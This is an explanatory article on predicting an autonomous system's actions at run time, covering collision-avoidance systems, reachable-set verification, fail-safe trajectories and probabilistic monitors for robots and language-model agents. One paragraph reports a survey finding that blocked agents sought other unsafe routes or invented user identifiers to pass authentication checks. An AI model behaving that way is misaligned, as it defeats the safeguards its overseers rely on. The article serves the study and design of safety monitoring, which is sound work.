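# Predicting what an autonomous system is about to do while it operates

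## What does it mean to predict a machine's next action while it is running?

Runtime prediction means forecasting what an autonomous system will do next, or what its behaviour will lead to, while the system is running and early enough to stop or change that behaviour. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and language-model agents, which are programs in which a model trained on text decides which emails to send, which files to edit or which commands to run. A second process running alongside the system makes the forecast. Airliners have carried such a process for decades to warn of collisions, but the idea is new for language-model agents.

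An imaginary delivery robot can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It is travelling along a pavement towards a kerb at 1.5 metres per second while a car comes up the road. Its state is everything that matters for what happens next, here the robot's position and speed, its distance to the kerb, and the car's position and speed. Ten times a second the robot carries out an action, which is a command to the wheels to speed up, hold or brake. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into that command, and it may be a page of code or a neural network. One trip from depot to doorstep is a run, which a log records as a sequence of states and actions. The monitor is a separate process that receives the log during the run and can raise an alarm or apply the brakes itself. Its horizon is how far ahead it forecasts. For this robot, a horizon of 20 steps is two seconds, or three metres of pavement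 at its present speed.

### Actions, states and broken rules

A monitor could forecast the robot's next action, such as whether the policy will brake. It could forecast the state that follows, such as where the robot and the car will be two seconds from now. Or it could forecast whether the robot will break a safety rule, for example that it must never be in the road when a car is less than 20 metres away.

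A good answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. The command "hold speed" is harmless on an empty street, so even predicting it perfectly doesn't establish whether it is dangerous without information about the car. A monitor can also predict the outcome without predicting the next command. If the robot needs 75 centimetres to stop and the kerb is 50 centimetres away, it will end up in the road whichever command the policy issues next.

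In practice, one kind of forecast is often used to make another. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes earlier work that estimates where other cars could be in the near future in order to judge whether a vehicle's proposed trajectory is safe. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, a talk on drones and mobile robots, Sankaranarayanan describes two ways to make such a judgment. In the first, the monitor infers from recent observations how the vehicle is being steered, runs the equations of motion forward, and computes the probability that the predicted positions overlap an unsafe region. This work used data from 45 minutes of drone flight over eastern Colorado, with forecasts 4 and 6 seconds ahead. In the second, the monitor keeps a finite list of goals the robot might have, such as reaching point A while avoiding a mountain, and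 works out which of them best explains the path so far. According to Sankaranarayanan, intents "vastly improve" on extrapolating past trajectories and allow forecasts further ahead, but they require a simplified model of how the robot moves and a narrow language for describing its possible goals.

### Reactive checks and predictive monitors

A reactive check evaluates only the present state and the proposed action. For the delivery robot, it might test whether the proposed command would put the wheels over the kerb within the next tenth of a second. At 1.5 metres per second the robot covers 15 centimetres in that time, so the check allows the command until the kerb is 15 centimetres away. If the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs 75 centimetres to stop, so the check blocks the command 60 centimetres too late.

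One can fix this particular check by rewriting the rule to forbid any speed from which the robot could not stop before the kerb. The new rule still refers only to the present state, but whoever wrote it has already done the forecasting and put the result in a formula. This works for braking because stopping distance can be calculated from speed. It is much harder when the danger depends on what a learned policy or a pedestrian will do over the next minute.

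*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a household example. A user tells a robot to prepare dinner, and the robot turns on the stove. It then receives a second request, to fetch a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Nothing the robot does in its first nine minutes away breaks this rule. A predictive monitor estimates what will happen over a stated number of future steps or seconds. Here it would track the stove, the robot's location and the time elapsed, and would send the robot back or switch the stove off before the ten minutes were up.

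Some evidence from software agents suggests that judging actions one at a time is not enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes systems that check each action against rules, adding milliseconds of delay. It reports that even where enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. After a block, agents looked for another unsafe route or made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The remaining tasks include both those that went wrong and those that were merely unfinished, so the 5% figure does not measure how much harm got through. It also does not show that a forecast would have done better.

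A general definition of a predictive monitor needs two ingredients. Let $h$ be the history of the run so far, meaning everything the monitor has received up to now, and let $k$ be the horizon in steps. The monitor is then a function that turns the history into a number between 0 and 1:

$$M_k(h) = \Pr(\text{a bad event occurs within the next } k \text{ steps} \mid h).$$

This simplifies the definition in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) for AI systems whose internals nobody can inspect. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability passes a threshold. Some methods don't return a probability and establish only whether a bad event is impossible (probability zero) or whether it has become inevitable (probability one).

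Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, arrive at much the same function, but note that the risk depends on the true states of the world, while the monitor gets only observations. In their example, an autonomous plane approaches a runway with vehicles on it. The danger depends on where the vehicles are, but the cameras show only where they appear to be. If a monitor is scored by its mean squared error, its best possible output is the average of the true risk over all the situations that fit the observations, weighted by how likely each one is. For the delivery robot, suppose a parked van hides part of the road. The risk is 60% if there is a car behind the van and zero if there isn't, and there is a car in one case out of ten. The best output is then 6%, although the true risk is never 6% in any individual case. Skurka and colleagues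 therefore look for cautious monitors, whose output never falls below that of the ideal one.

### Why wait until the machine is running?

Predicting all of a robot's actions before it leaves the depot is impractical because it could meet too many different situations. If a street scene is described by ten quantities, each with ten possible values, there are ten billion scenes to test. Aviation met this problem long ago. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) write that flight tests alone cannot provide enough data for a complete assessment, so they also use models and simulated encounters. Alamdari and colleagues make a similar point about agents whose behaviour keeps evolving over long periods of work.

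The problem is smaller at run time because the monitor has to consider only one scene, with one car and one kerb at a distance the sensors can measure. The planner has proposed one manoeuvre, or perhaps a handful, and the monitor has to predict only a few seconds ahead. A project on just-in-time verification in Munich is based on this simplification. The present state is never known perfectly, as the landing plane example shows, but the uncertainty about one scene is far smaller than the variety of all scenes.

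A prediction about a running machine must be ready before the machine acts. A verifier in a laboratory can run overnight, but a delivery robot issues its next command in a tenth of a second. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, observe that model checking (an exhaustive search through the behaviours a mathematical model allows) would solve the prediction problem precisely, but generally takes too much computation to run during operation. They use machine learning to approximate the answer with less computation. The time limit can also restrict how much data a forecast uses. Salfner (2010), in *Proactive Fault Management*, a lecture on predicting failures in computer servers, reports that an operator could record up to 4,200 parameters on a real system, but that usually no more than five were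 practical to measure and process in real time for a forecast one to five minutes ahead.

The delays reported for recent monitors look acceptable, though they can't be ranked because they come from different machines and tasks. *Predictive Varanus* (2026), which monitors a rover mission, needs 1.84 milliseconds per event, 1.64 of them for prediction. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, averages 25 milliseconds per call. Wang and colleagues report delays of under 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for driving. A delay of 100 milliseconds would take up the whole interval between two of the delivery robot's commands.

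Designers can also do much of the work before operation. ACAS X, the newest collision avoidance system for aircraft, uses a table computed in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers of ACAS X reduce a vertical encounter to five quantities: the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. They then work backwards from the moment of collision to compute how good each available manoeuvre is for every combination of these quantities. In flight, the computer only has to estimate the present state and look up the answer in the table.

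### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose the delivery robot approaches 1,000 kerbs with the monitor's alarm disconnected from the brakes, so that an alarm never stops the robot. The robot breaks the rule in 20 of these approaches. Each approach falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether the robot broke the rule.

| | Rule broken | Rule kept | Total |
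|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four alarms are false, despite the high recall and low false alarm rate, because safe cases outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1.

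The imbalance can be far more extreme. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. Even allowing for the collisions that warnings have prevented, nearly every alarm must concern an encounter that would have ended safely. Around Boston, Kuchar and Drumm counted 1,725 instructions to manoeuvre between June 2005 and January 2006, roughly one every 116 flight hours. They attribute many of these to aircraft passing each other safely in good visibility. Such alarms distract crews and may lead them to distrust the equipment. Salfner warns that frequent wrong predictions, whether false alarms or missed failures, can leave a server less available than it would be without prediction.

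Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower threshold, the robot's monitor might catch all 20 dangers but also sound on 196 of the safe approaches, which would reduce precision to 9%.

The table leaves out lead time, the time between an alarm and the event it warns of. Two monitors can have identical counts while one gives two seconds of warning and the other a tenth of a second. The delivery robot takes a second to brake, so only the first monitor leaves it enough time to stop. A monitor with a fixed horizon cannot give more lead time than that horizon, and often gives less, because the estimated risk may not cross the threshold until late. A lower tolerance for risk gives earlier warnings. In their driving tests, Wang and colleagues report warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at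 stricter settings, though typical warnings were shorter.

### From collision warning to language-model agents

Interest in automatic collision warning goes back to the mid-1950s, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Further collisions near San Diego in 1978 and at Cerritos, California, in 1986 led Congress to require such equipment, and the first commercial units of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) flew in 1990. TCAS projects each aircraft's current velocity in a straight line and estimates the time to the closest approach. According to Kuchar and Drumm, it gives a spoken warning of traffic 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, and an instruction such as "climb, climb" 15 to 35 seconds before. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and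 about 62 when both carried it and both crews responded.

TCAS can predict wrongly when a crew does not follow its instructions. In July 2002 two aircraft with working TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had told the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they descended. The software kept assuming that their aircraft was climbing, so it wrongly predicted adequate separation until the last few seconds and never reversed its instruction. ACAS X was designed to be less brittle and to give fewer nuisance alerts. It assigns probabilities to what the other aircraft may do and to how long the pilot takes to respond. Both systems advise the pilot, while the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on some fighter aircraft takes the controls if the pilot does not react.

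Computer scientists came to the subject through runtime verification, a field named after a 2001 workshop, in which a monitor compares a running program with a rule written in formal logic. A common scheme has three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and not yet decided. Without a model of the program, the monitor can't report a violation until no imaginable continuation could satisfy the rule. For a rule like "never enter the road", that means waiting until the robot is in the road. A model of what the system can actually do rules out many of these continuations, so the monitor can report a violation sooner. *Predictive Varanus* applies this method to its rover. If the rover does something the model does not allow, the monitor rejects the run at that event. If every step so far has been allowed but every continuation in the model would break a rule, the monitor reports the violation before it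 happens.

Monitors for language-model agents began mostly as reactive rule checkers. Wang and colleagues put AgentSpec and GuardAgent, two earlier tools that check an agent's actions against written rules, in this group and present their own system as a move to prediction. By August 2026, *DreamGuard* could describe a class of "proactive" guardrails and compare itself with several of them. "Proactive" is broader than "predictive" as defined above, because it includes guardrails that judge an action in light of the run so far as well as those that explicitly look ahead.

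## Can everything the machine might do next be computed in time?

A monitor can sometimes rule out an accident without predicting which action a machine will choose. For a car, the monitor needs bounds on the current position and speed, on how hard the car can accelerate, brake and steer, and on disturbances such as wind. From these bounds it computes the reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in at a given time. If none of those states is a collision, the car will not collide at that time, whichever actions its policy selects.

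Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, give the definition in symbols. The system starts somewhere in a set $\mathcal{X}_0$, and its inputs (commands and disturbances) stay within a set $\mathcal{U}$. If $\xi(t; x_0, u)$ is the state after time $t$ from the start $x_0$ under the inputs $u$, the reachable set is

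$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, \xi(t; x_0, u) \;:\; x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ u(s) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } 0 \le s \le t \,\}.$$

Suppose a car's measured speed is 15 metres per second, with an error of up to 0.5, and that for the next half second it may hold its speed or accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. After that half second, it has travelled between 7.25 and 8 metres, and its speed is between 14.5 and 16.5 metres per second. These ranges form a rectangle on a graph of position against speed, but the rectangle is larger than the true reachable set because it includes impossible combinations. For example, a car cannot be doing 16.5 metres per second after travelling only 7.25 metres, because to reach that speed it must have started at 15.5 and accelerated at the maximum rate throughout, which would have taken it 8 metres.

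Wetzlinger and colleagues note that programs can compute the exact set of states a machine might reach only in rare special cases. Programs usually compute an over-approximation instead, which is a larger shape certain to enclose the exact set. If the larger shape misses every obstacle, so does the exact set, and the monitor can correctly call the plan safe. If the larger shape touches an obstacle, the exact set may or may not touch it, so the monitor rejects the plan, sometimes mistakenly. Proving that the danger is real requires a shape that lies wholly inside the exact set. Wetzlinger and colleagues compute both kinds of shape and tighten them until one settles the question.

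The program works in small time steps. It sends the whole set of starting states through the equations of motion, joins the old and new sets with straight lines to cover the moments in between, and enlarges the result to allow for curved paths. It then adds everything the uncertain inputs could contribute. To keep the computation fast, it stores each set as a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and a list of line segments. The list grows at every step, so the program occasionally replaces some segments with a box around them, which makes the set slightly larger than necessary.

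This proof is about the equations that model the car, so it applies on the road only if the real car can do nothing that the equations exclude.

### Two cars in a line

Suppose the car in the example is following another car that is also travelling at 15 metres per second. The plan for the rear car is to drive on for half a second, accelerating at up to 2 m/s², and then brake at 6 m/s² until it stops. The front car may brake at 8 m/s² at any moment. In the worst case, the rear car is actually travelling at 15.5 metres per second and accelerates for the full half second, while the front car brakes immediately.

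During the half second the rear car covers $15.5 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 8.0$ metres and reaches 16.5 metres per second. It then needs $16.5^2/(2 \times 6) \approx 22.7$ metres to stop. The front car stops after $15^2/(2 \times 8) \approx 14.1$ metres. The gap at the start must therefore exceed

$$8.0 + 22.7 - 14.1 \approx 16.6 \text{ metres}.$$

Comparing the stopping points is enough here because the rear car is faster than the front car until it stops, so the gap keeps shrinking until then. A gap of 20 metres passes with 3.4 metres to spare. A gap of 15 metres fails, which means only that a crash is possible within the assumed limits, not that the monitor predicts one. The front car will probably drive on as before.

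A cruder calculation can make the program reject safe gaps, but it never makes it accept a dangerous one. If the program rounded the 8 metres up to 10 to save time, it would require 18.6 metres and reject a safe gap of 18 metres.

### Keeping a checked way to stop

Braking to a standstill is the simplest fail-safe trajectory, a checked manoeuvre that brings the system to a safe state and that the system always keeps ready. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich made such manoeuvres the core of justITSELF, the project on just-in-time verification. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff had published on verifying road vehicles during operation in 2020. CORDIS's *Just-in-time Self-Verification of Autonomous Systems*, the project's final report on the European Commission's research portal, describes a cycle that the vehicle repeats as it drives:

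1. A planner proposes a long-term trajectory. It can use machine learning, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
2. The verifier takes only the first part of this trajectory and attaches a fail-safe trajectory to the end of it.
3. It computes the reachable sets of the surrounding traffic and checks that the combined manoeuvre stays clear of them.
4. If the manoeuvre passes, the vehicle drives the first part. If not, it starts the fail-safe trajectory from the last successful check.

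Most of the long-term plan is left unchecked because uncertainty about other road users grows quickly. If another vehicle can accelerate in any direction at up to 10 m/s², its possible positions after $t$ seconds fill a circle of radius $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times t^2$. That is 5 metres after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three. In a check over ten seconds, the whole road would count as blocked. Also, many plans that look unsafe over their full length become safe a moment later, once the other vehicles have moved on.

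*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018), which builds on the Munich method, explains by induction why the vehicle stays safe. The condition is that the vehicle starts each cycle safe and with a verified fail-safe trajectory. A parked car with its brakes on meets this condition for the first cycle. If the new plan passes verification, the vehicle drives the first part and arrives at the beginning of a new verified fail-safe trajectory. If the new plan fails, the vehicle follows the old fail-safe trajectory. In both cases, the condition holds again at the start of the next cycle.

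In the two-car example, suppose the 20-metre gap passes the check, the rear car was actually doing 15 metres per second, and the front car doesn't brake. Half a second later, the rear car is doing 16 metres per second and the gap is 19.75 metres. The planner proposes another half second of acceleration, but this would need a gap of 19.96 metres (again allowing for a speed error of 0.5 metres per second), so the verifier rejects it because the gap is 21 centimetres too short. The planner might then propose holding the speed, which needs 16.9 metres and passes. If it proposes nothing else in time, the car brakes at 6 m/s², as the first check already allowed.

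The induction also requires the fail-safe trajectory to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) calls this an invariably safe state and gives the example of a car on a motorway that has handed over to a cruise controller proven correct. A standstill is less obviously safe, since another driver may hit the stopped car from behind. Orzechowski and colleagues exclude most such crashes because they consider the rear driver to blame.

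### Getting the answer in time

To meet the time limit, justITSELF always has some answer ready. It starts with the reachable sets from the previous sensor reading. Those sets contained everything the other vehicles could do up to the old horizon, so half a second later they still hold for the time left before that horizon, and a new reading can only narrow them.

The verifier then tightens the sets for as long as time remains. It describes each vehicle with several models of increasing complexity and computes a set for each. Orzechowski and colleagues use two models. One limits only the acceleration, which gives the growing circle described above. The other keeps the vehicle in its lane and below a top speed. Everything the vehicle can do under both assumptions lies in both sets, so the verifier can keep only their overlap, which is smaller than either set. If the deadline arrives before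 the second set is ready, the verifier uses the first and may refuse a good plan. This is an anytime algorithm, meaning one that can stop early and still give a usable answer.

When a car appears from a side street, the verifier computes a separate set for it. A single model of all vehicles and their reactions to each other would take too long to compute, and nobody knows how they will react anyway. Instead, the verifier removes only combinations that cannot occur, such as two vehicles in the same place.

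Computing time depends heavily on the question. Wetzlinger and colleagues' program took 64 seconds to prove that a car following a planned path would stay clear of six other vehicles and the edges of the road. The scene lasted a few seconds but contained 170 regions occupied by traffic and 460 pieces of road boundary, and the program chose its own accuracy settings. It ran offline and would be far too slow on board. Lin and colleagues report an average of 0.033 seconds for checking driving actions with a simpler model. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a time of 0.034 seconds for planning two trajectories four seconds ahead among four other vehicles, using ellipses in place of more exact shapes.

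There is less evidence from real machines. The Munich project tested its verification method while driving EDGAR, the group's research car, and on a robot working near people. The final report on CORDIS describes these tests as demonstrations and gives no collision counts, refusal rates or computing times for them. Yang and colleagues ran their planner in simulation and on one-tenth-scale vehicles.

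### Futures made of events

Some machines are easier to describe by events than by positions and speeds. The rover in *Predictive Varanus* inspects five waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. It continues after a green radiation reading, but must abort the mission and return to the entrance after an orange or red one. Its designers wrote these rules as a process model, a finite list of the situations the rover can be in and the events that can follow in each. The monitor uses this model instead of equations of motion.

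The monitor also uses the map to reject a run, for instance when the rover heads for another waypoint after a red reading. A rejection means that the map no longer describes the rover, so forecasts based on the map can't be trusted. The rover may still be obeying the rule being monitored.

If an event passes the gate, the monitor checks the futures that the map still allows. It can report a violation if all of them break the rule, or report that the rule is guaranteed if none of them do. If only some break the rule, the verdict stays open. To check all the futures at once, the monitor combines the map with an automaton for the rule and, separately, with one for the rule's opposite, then tests whether each combination still has a permitted path ahead.

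Over 27 runs, the warnings came a little earlier than without prediction. In an undisturbed mission of 25 events, the monitor determined by event 17 that the rover would visit every waypoint. After a red reading, it determined two events before the abort that the mission could no longer succeed. On the rejected runs, prediction did not bring the verdict forward. The gains are measured in events, so the lead time in seconds depends on how long the rover takes to drive back to the entrance. They grow when one event determines many later ones. In artificial models where one event determined the next 20, the verdict came 21 events before the outcome was plain.

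Prediction time rises steeply with the size of the map. For densely connected artificial models, prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds per event with 10 situations, 65 milliseconds with 100 and more than 700 milliseconds with 200. The largest models also needed six and a half minutes of preparation. *Predictive Varanus* attributes the delays to the present software and suggests a faster replacement, but for now prediction with a densely connected map of 200 situations would be too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second.

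### Checking a language model's driving

The planner in the Munich scheme can be a language model because it needs no proof of its own. Lin and colleagues' system, SANDRA, describes the traffic scene in text and prompts the model for its three best driving actions in order of preference. Each action combines a speed command (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane command (stay, left or right). SANDRA translates each action into a logical formula, so that "accelerate" becomes an acceleration above 0.2 m/s² throughout the horizon. It then computes which states the car could reach while carrying out the action and avoiding other traffic. If this set becomes empty before the horizon, SANDRA rejects the action and tries the next. If all three fail, or the language model responds too late, the car follows its fail-safe trajectory.

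In one recorded scene, a car approaches traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o, first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The set of safe states was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the car in front could occupy all of it. Changing lanes at constant speed also failed. Slowing down in the current lane passed the check until Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules to it. The car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids, so SANDRA fell back on stopping.

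SANDRA overestimates where other vehicles could be, which is cautious. It also overestimates where its own car could go, which is optimistic, because the computed set may contain states that no real manoeuvre reaches. An empty set therefore proves that the car cannot carry out an action, but a non-empty set does not prove that it can, so a planner still has to find a drivable path inside the set. The independently checked fail-safe trajectory matters most when the planner cannot find one.

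In SANDRA, the language model took much longer than verification. GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds to answer, during which a car at 15 metres per second covers 83 metres. A smaller model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. Verification took 0.033 seconds, during which the car moves half a metre.

Lin and colleagues compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, on a simulated motorway with three combinations of lane count and traffic density. One version of SANDRA checked actions against the most likely movements of other cars, and another checked them against all movements within the assumed limits.

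| Driver | Runs without a collision, by traffic setting | Steps spent on fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | not applicable |
| SANDRA, likeliest movements | 83%, 73%, 83% | about 7% |
| SANDRA, all movements | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4–8% |
| SANDRA, all movements and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | about 26% |

The difference between the second and third rows is the best evidence in these tests for bounding everything a driver might do. In light traffic, SANDRA even had more collisions than DiLu when it checked against the most likely movements. But the sample is small. Each figure comes from 30 six-second runs made from ten starting situations, and all the simulated cars follow the same standard driver model. Lin and colleagues have not yet put SANDRA in a real vehicle.

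### The price of caution

A reachable set gives an emergency stop the same weight as steady driving, so a car that prepares for everything in the set may hardly move. Estimating how likely each manoeuvre is requires data from past runs. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this caution on speed and safety, using recorded motorway traffic in which another car cuts in. A planner that allowed for accelerations of up to 3 m/s² in every direction averaged 15.75 metres per second and never collided, while one that relied on a single forecast averaged 19.86 and collided in 27% of runs.

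Their own planner averaged 19.31, also without a collision. It starts with a narrow estimate of how each driver accelerates and widens it whenever the driver exceeds it. The planner also computes a normal trajectory and a cautious one that share their first 0.4 seconds, so the car can drive briskly while keeping the cautious option available, much as in the Munich scheme. But the closest approach to another vehicle fell from 6.53 metres to 1.48, and the safety proof holds only while drivers stay within the learned estimates. The collision rates in the comparison are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were few runs.

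SANDRA's results suggest that caution reduces progress less, at least in light traffic. When it checked against all movements, the car travelled only 3 metres less than DiLu, which covered 116.5 metres. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance to 85.6 metres, mainly because the simulator often started the car too close to the one in front and the rules made it brake until the gap was right. Caution also led to more needless hard braking. Without the traffic rules, the version that checked all movements complied with the rule against such braking for only 16 of its 30 steps in light traffic, compared with 24 for DiLu.

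A monitor can also correct a single command without changing the rest of the plan. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, describe a cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind another car. Without the monitor, a faulty controller accelerates until it breaks this rule. The monitor uses reachability analysis to delay the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, blocks a later one, and inserts commands to cruise at 5.22 seconds and to slow down at 10.67 seconds. The car keeps its distance and never makes an emergency stop. In this example the car in front always drives at 50 kilometres per hour, so the corrections are safe only if it never brakes.

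### Does the model cover the real system?

The table below tests the assumption about the front car's braking by changing only its assumed limit. The rear car's plan stays the same in every row.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap the rear car needs |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 2.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 16.6 m |
| 10 m/s² | 19.4 m |
| 12 m/s² | 21.3 m |
| It hits something and stops dead | 30.7 m |

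The 20-metre gap is safe in the first three rows and unsafe in the last two. Yang and colleagues use the 3 m/s² limit for their worst case, Orzechowski and colleagues use 10 m/s² in an illustration, and Lin and colleagues set 12 m/s² for the vehicles around SANDRA. Because these limits differ, "provably safe" means something different in each paper.

A model can also leave out something the machine itself does. The safe-distance rule in SANDRA assumes that the following car holds its speed during its reaction time. For the two cars, this would reduce the required gap from 16.6 metres to 13.7, and the 15-metre gap would pass. If the car's policy can make it accelerate during that half second, that result is wrong, and more computing will not reveal the error.

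Engineers usually fit a model to a machine by choosing the single value that best matches their measurements. The Munich group's justITSELF instead looks for a range of values wide enough to reproduce the real system's behaviour. Suppose test stops showed braking anywhere between 5.8 and 6.4 m/s². The check would use 5.8, and the required gap would grow to 17.4 metres. This works well for variation that shows up in the tests, but it doesn't help on a road covered in wet leaves if every test took place on dry asphalt. The gate in *Predictive Varanus* can detect a mismatch when it occurs, but only after the rover has done something unexpected.

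Every check also depends on sensor data. Orzechowski and colleagues say theirs relies on the car's estimate of its own position, its detection of obstacles and hidden areas, and the map. Their contribution is a way to account for vehicles the car cannot see. Wherever the edge of the car's view crosses a relevant lane, they place an imaginary vehicle with a range of possible positions, directions and speeds, and compute its reachable set as if it were real. They do not compute such a set for a pedestrian who is in view but whom the software fails to detect.

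Drivers who break the law are the hardest case, because the method leaves some of them out on purpose. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest allowing for ordinary speeding, such as 110% of the limit, and excluding extreme speeding, where the automated car would not be to blame for a collision. If the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, the method then assumes that a hidden car 50 metres from a junction needs at least 3.3 seconds to reach it. A car doing 90 gets there in 2 seconds, and the proof does not cover it. Lin and colleagues likewise promise to avoid collisions only while others obey the assumed rules and limits.

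They argue that an automated car should not cause accidents, but that nobody can promise it will never be in one. This is a reasonable standard for assigning blame, but it is less comforting to a passenger. The group could raise the assumed top speed until it covered nearly every driver, but this would lead to larger sets and more refusals. Yang and colleagues widen the limits for an individual driver who exceeds them, which protects the car if that driver is reckless again but not necessarily the first time.

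## How can past runs show how likely a violation is?

Reachable sets don't include how often a machine does each of the things it could do, but a monitor can estimate this from logs of earlier runs. If a household robot has left the kitchen with the stove on 100 times, and stayed away too long on 30 of those trips, the monitor can estimate the chance that it will stay away too long on the next such trip at about 30%.

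No two runs are identical, so a monitor that searched its logs for an exact match would find nothing to count. ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues first called Pro2Guard, instead groups moments that share the same details relevant to the safety rule. It treats each group as a state and counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. These counts are used to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state.

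### From logs to a table of chances

Someone who knows the domain first writes a few statements, called predicates, that are either true or false at any moment. The stove rule needs three: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the time limit for being away has passed. A program then replaces each recorded moment with three answers, one for each predicate. A moment when the robot is standing beside a lit stove becomes "yes, yes, no", regardless of what the robot is holding or which way it is facing.

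Three predicates allow at most eight states and ten allow 1,024, so the designers remove combinations that cannot occur. They also rule out impossible moves between states, such as a crashed car reaching its destination in the same run. According to Wang and colleagues, describing a domain this way took about 200 lines of code for household robots and 250 for driving.

The remaining step is to count the moves between states in the logs. In their stove example, the logs contain 184 moves out of the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", and 31 of these lead to "stove on, robot in the kitchen". The estimated chance of that move is therefore 31/184, or about 17%.

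Plain counting has an awkward consequence when logs are short, because any move that never occurred gets a chance of zero. ProbGuard's remedy is smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every permitted move. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ the number of all moves out of state $i$, and $k_i$ the number of moves permitted from there, the estimate becomes

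$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

Suppose three moves are permitted from the kitchen. Smoothing hardly changes the 17% estimate, and it gives a move that never occurred a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. In a state with only four recorded moves, the same formula gives an unseen move a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. Smoothing raises the estimates for unseen harmless moves as well as dangerous ones, so it does not always make the monitor more cautious.

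### The chance of staying safe

A small invented chain with four states shows how the monitor uses the chances of single moves to work out how a whole run is likely to end. The run starts in "stove on, robot present". From there, it has a 0.6 chance of ending safely and a 0.4 chance of moving to "robot away". From "robot away", it has a 0.7 chance of returning to the first state and a 0.3 chance of becoming unsafe.

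Let $p$ be the chance of staying safe from "robot present" and $q$ the chance from "robot away". Each depends on the other:

$$p = 0.6 + 0.4q, \qquad q = 0.7p.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $p = 0.6 + 0.28p$, so $p = 0.6/0.72 \approx 0.83$ and $q \approx 0.58$. While the robot is at the stove, a violation can't happen in the next step, but the run still has a 17% chance of ending in one. Once the robot is away, the chance of a violation is 30% in the next step and 42% over the rest of the run, because a robot that returns may leave again.

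ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. At 0.7, it would stop this robot only when it is away from the stove. At 0.9, it would stop the robot in both states, even while it is standing at the stove and doing nothing wrong, so the robot could not cook dinner.

For larger chains, a program called a probabilistic model checker solves the equations, which takes an average of 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, ProbGuard can solve the equations for every state in advance and then look up the answer. The lookup takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and 28 milliseconds for a chain with 16 states.

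Rules with deadlines need one more step. One such rule is that a car must set off within ten seconds when the light is green and the way is clear. The state "green light, car stationary" does not include how long the car has been waiting, so ProbGuard adds a countdown to it. The countdown starts at 100 control cycles of a tenth of a second each, drops by one each cycle, and switches off if the car moves. If it runs out, the chain enters the unsafe state. A car with 90 cycles left is in a different state from a car with five left, so the chain can assign them different risks.

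### Early warnings and false alarms in a driving simulator

Wang and colleagues tested this on Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. They simulated seven scenarios, chosen because the car breaks a rule in them, and learned each chain from 30 runs. The rules were to stop within 10 seconds at a yellow light, to stop within 0.2 seconds when very close to a red light, to stop within 20 seconds in a traffic jam, and never to collide.

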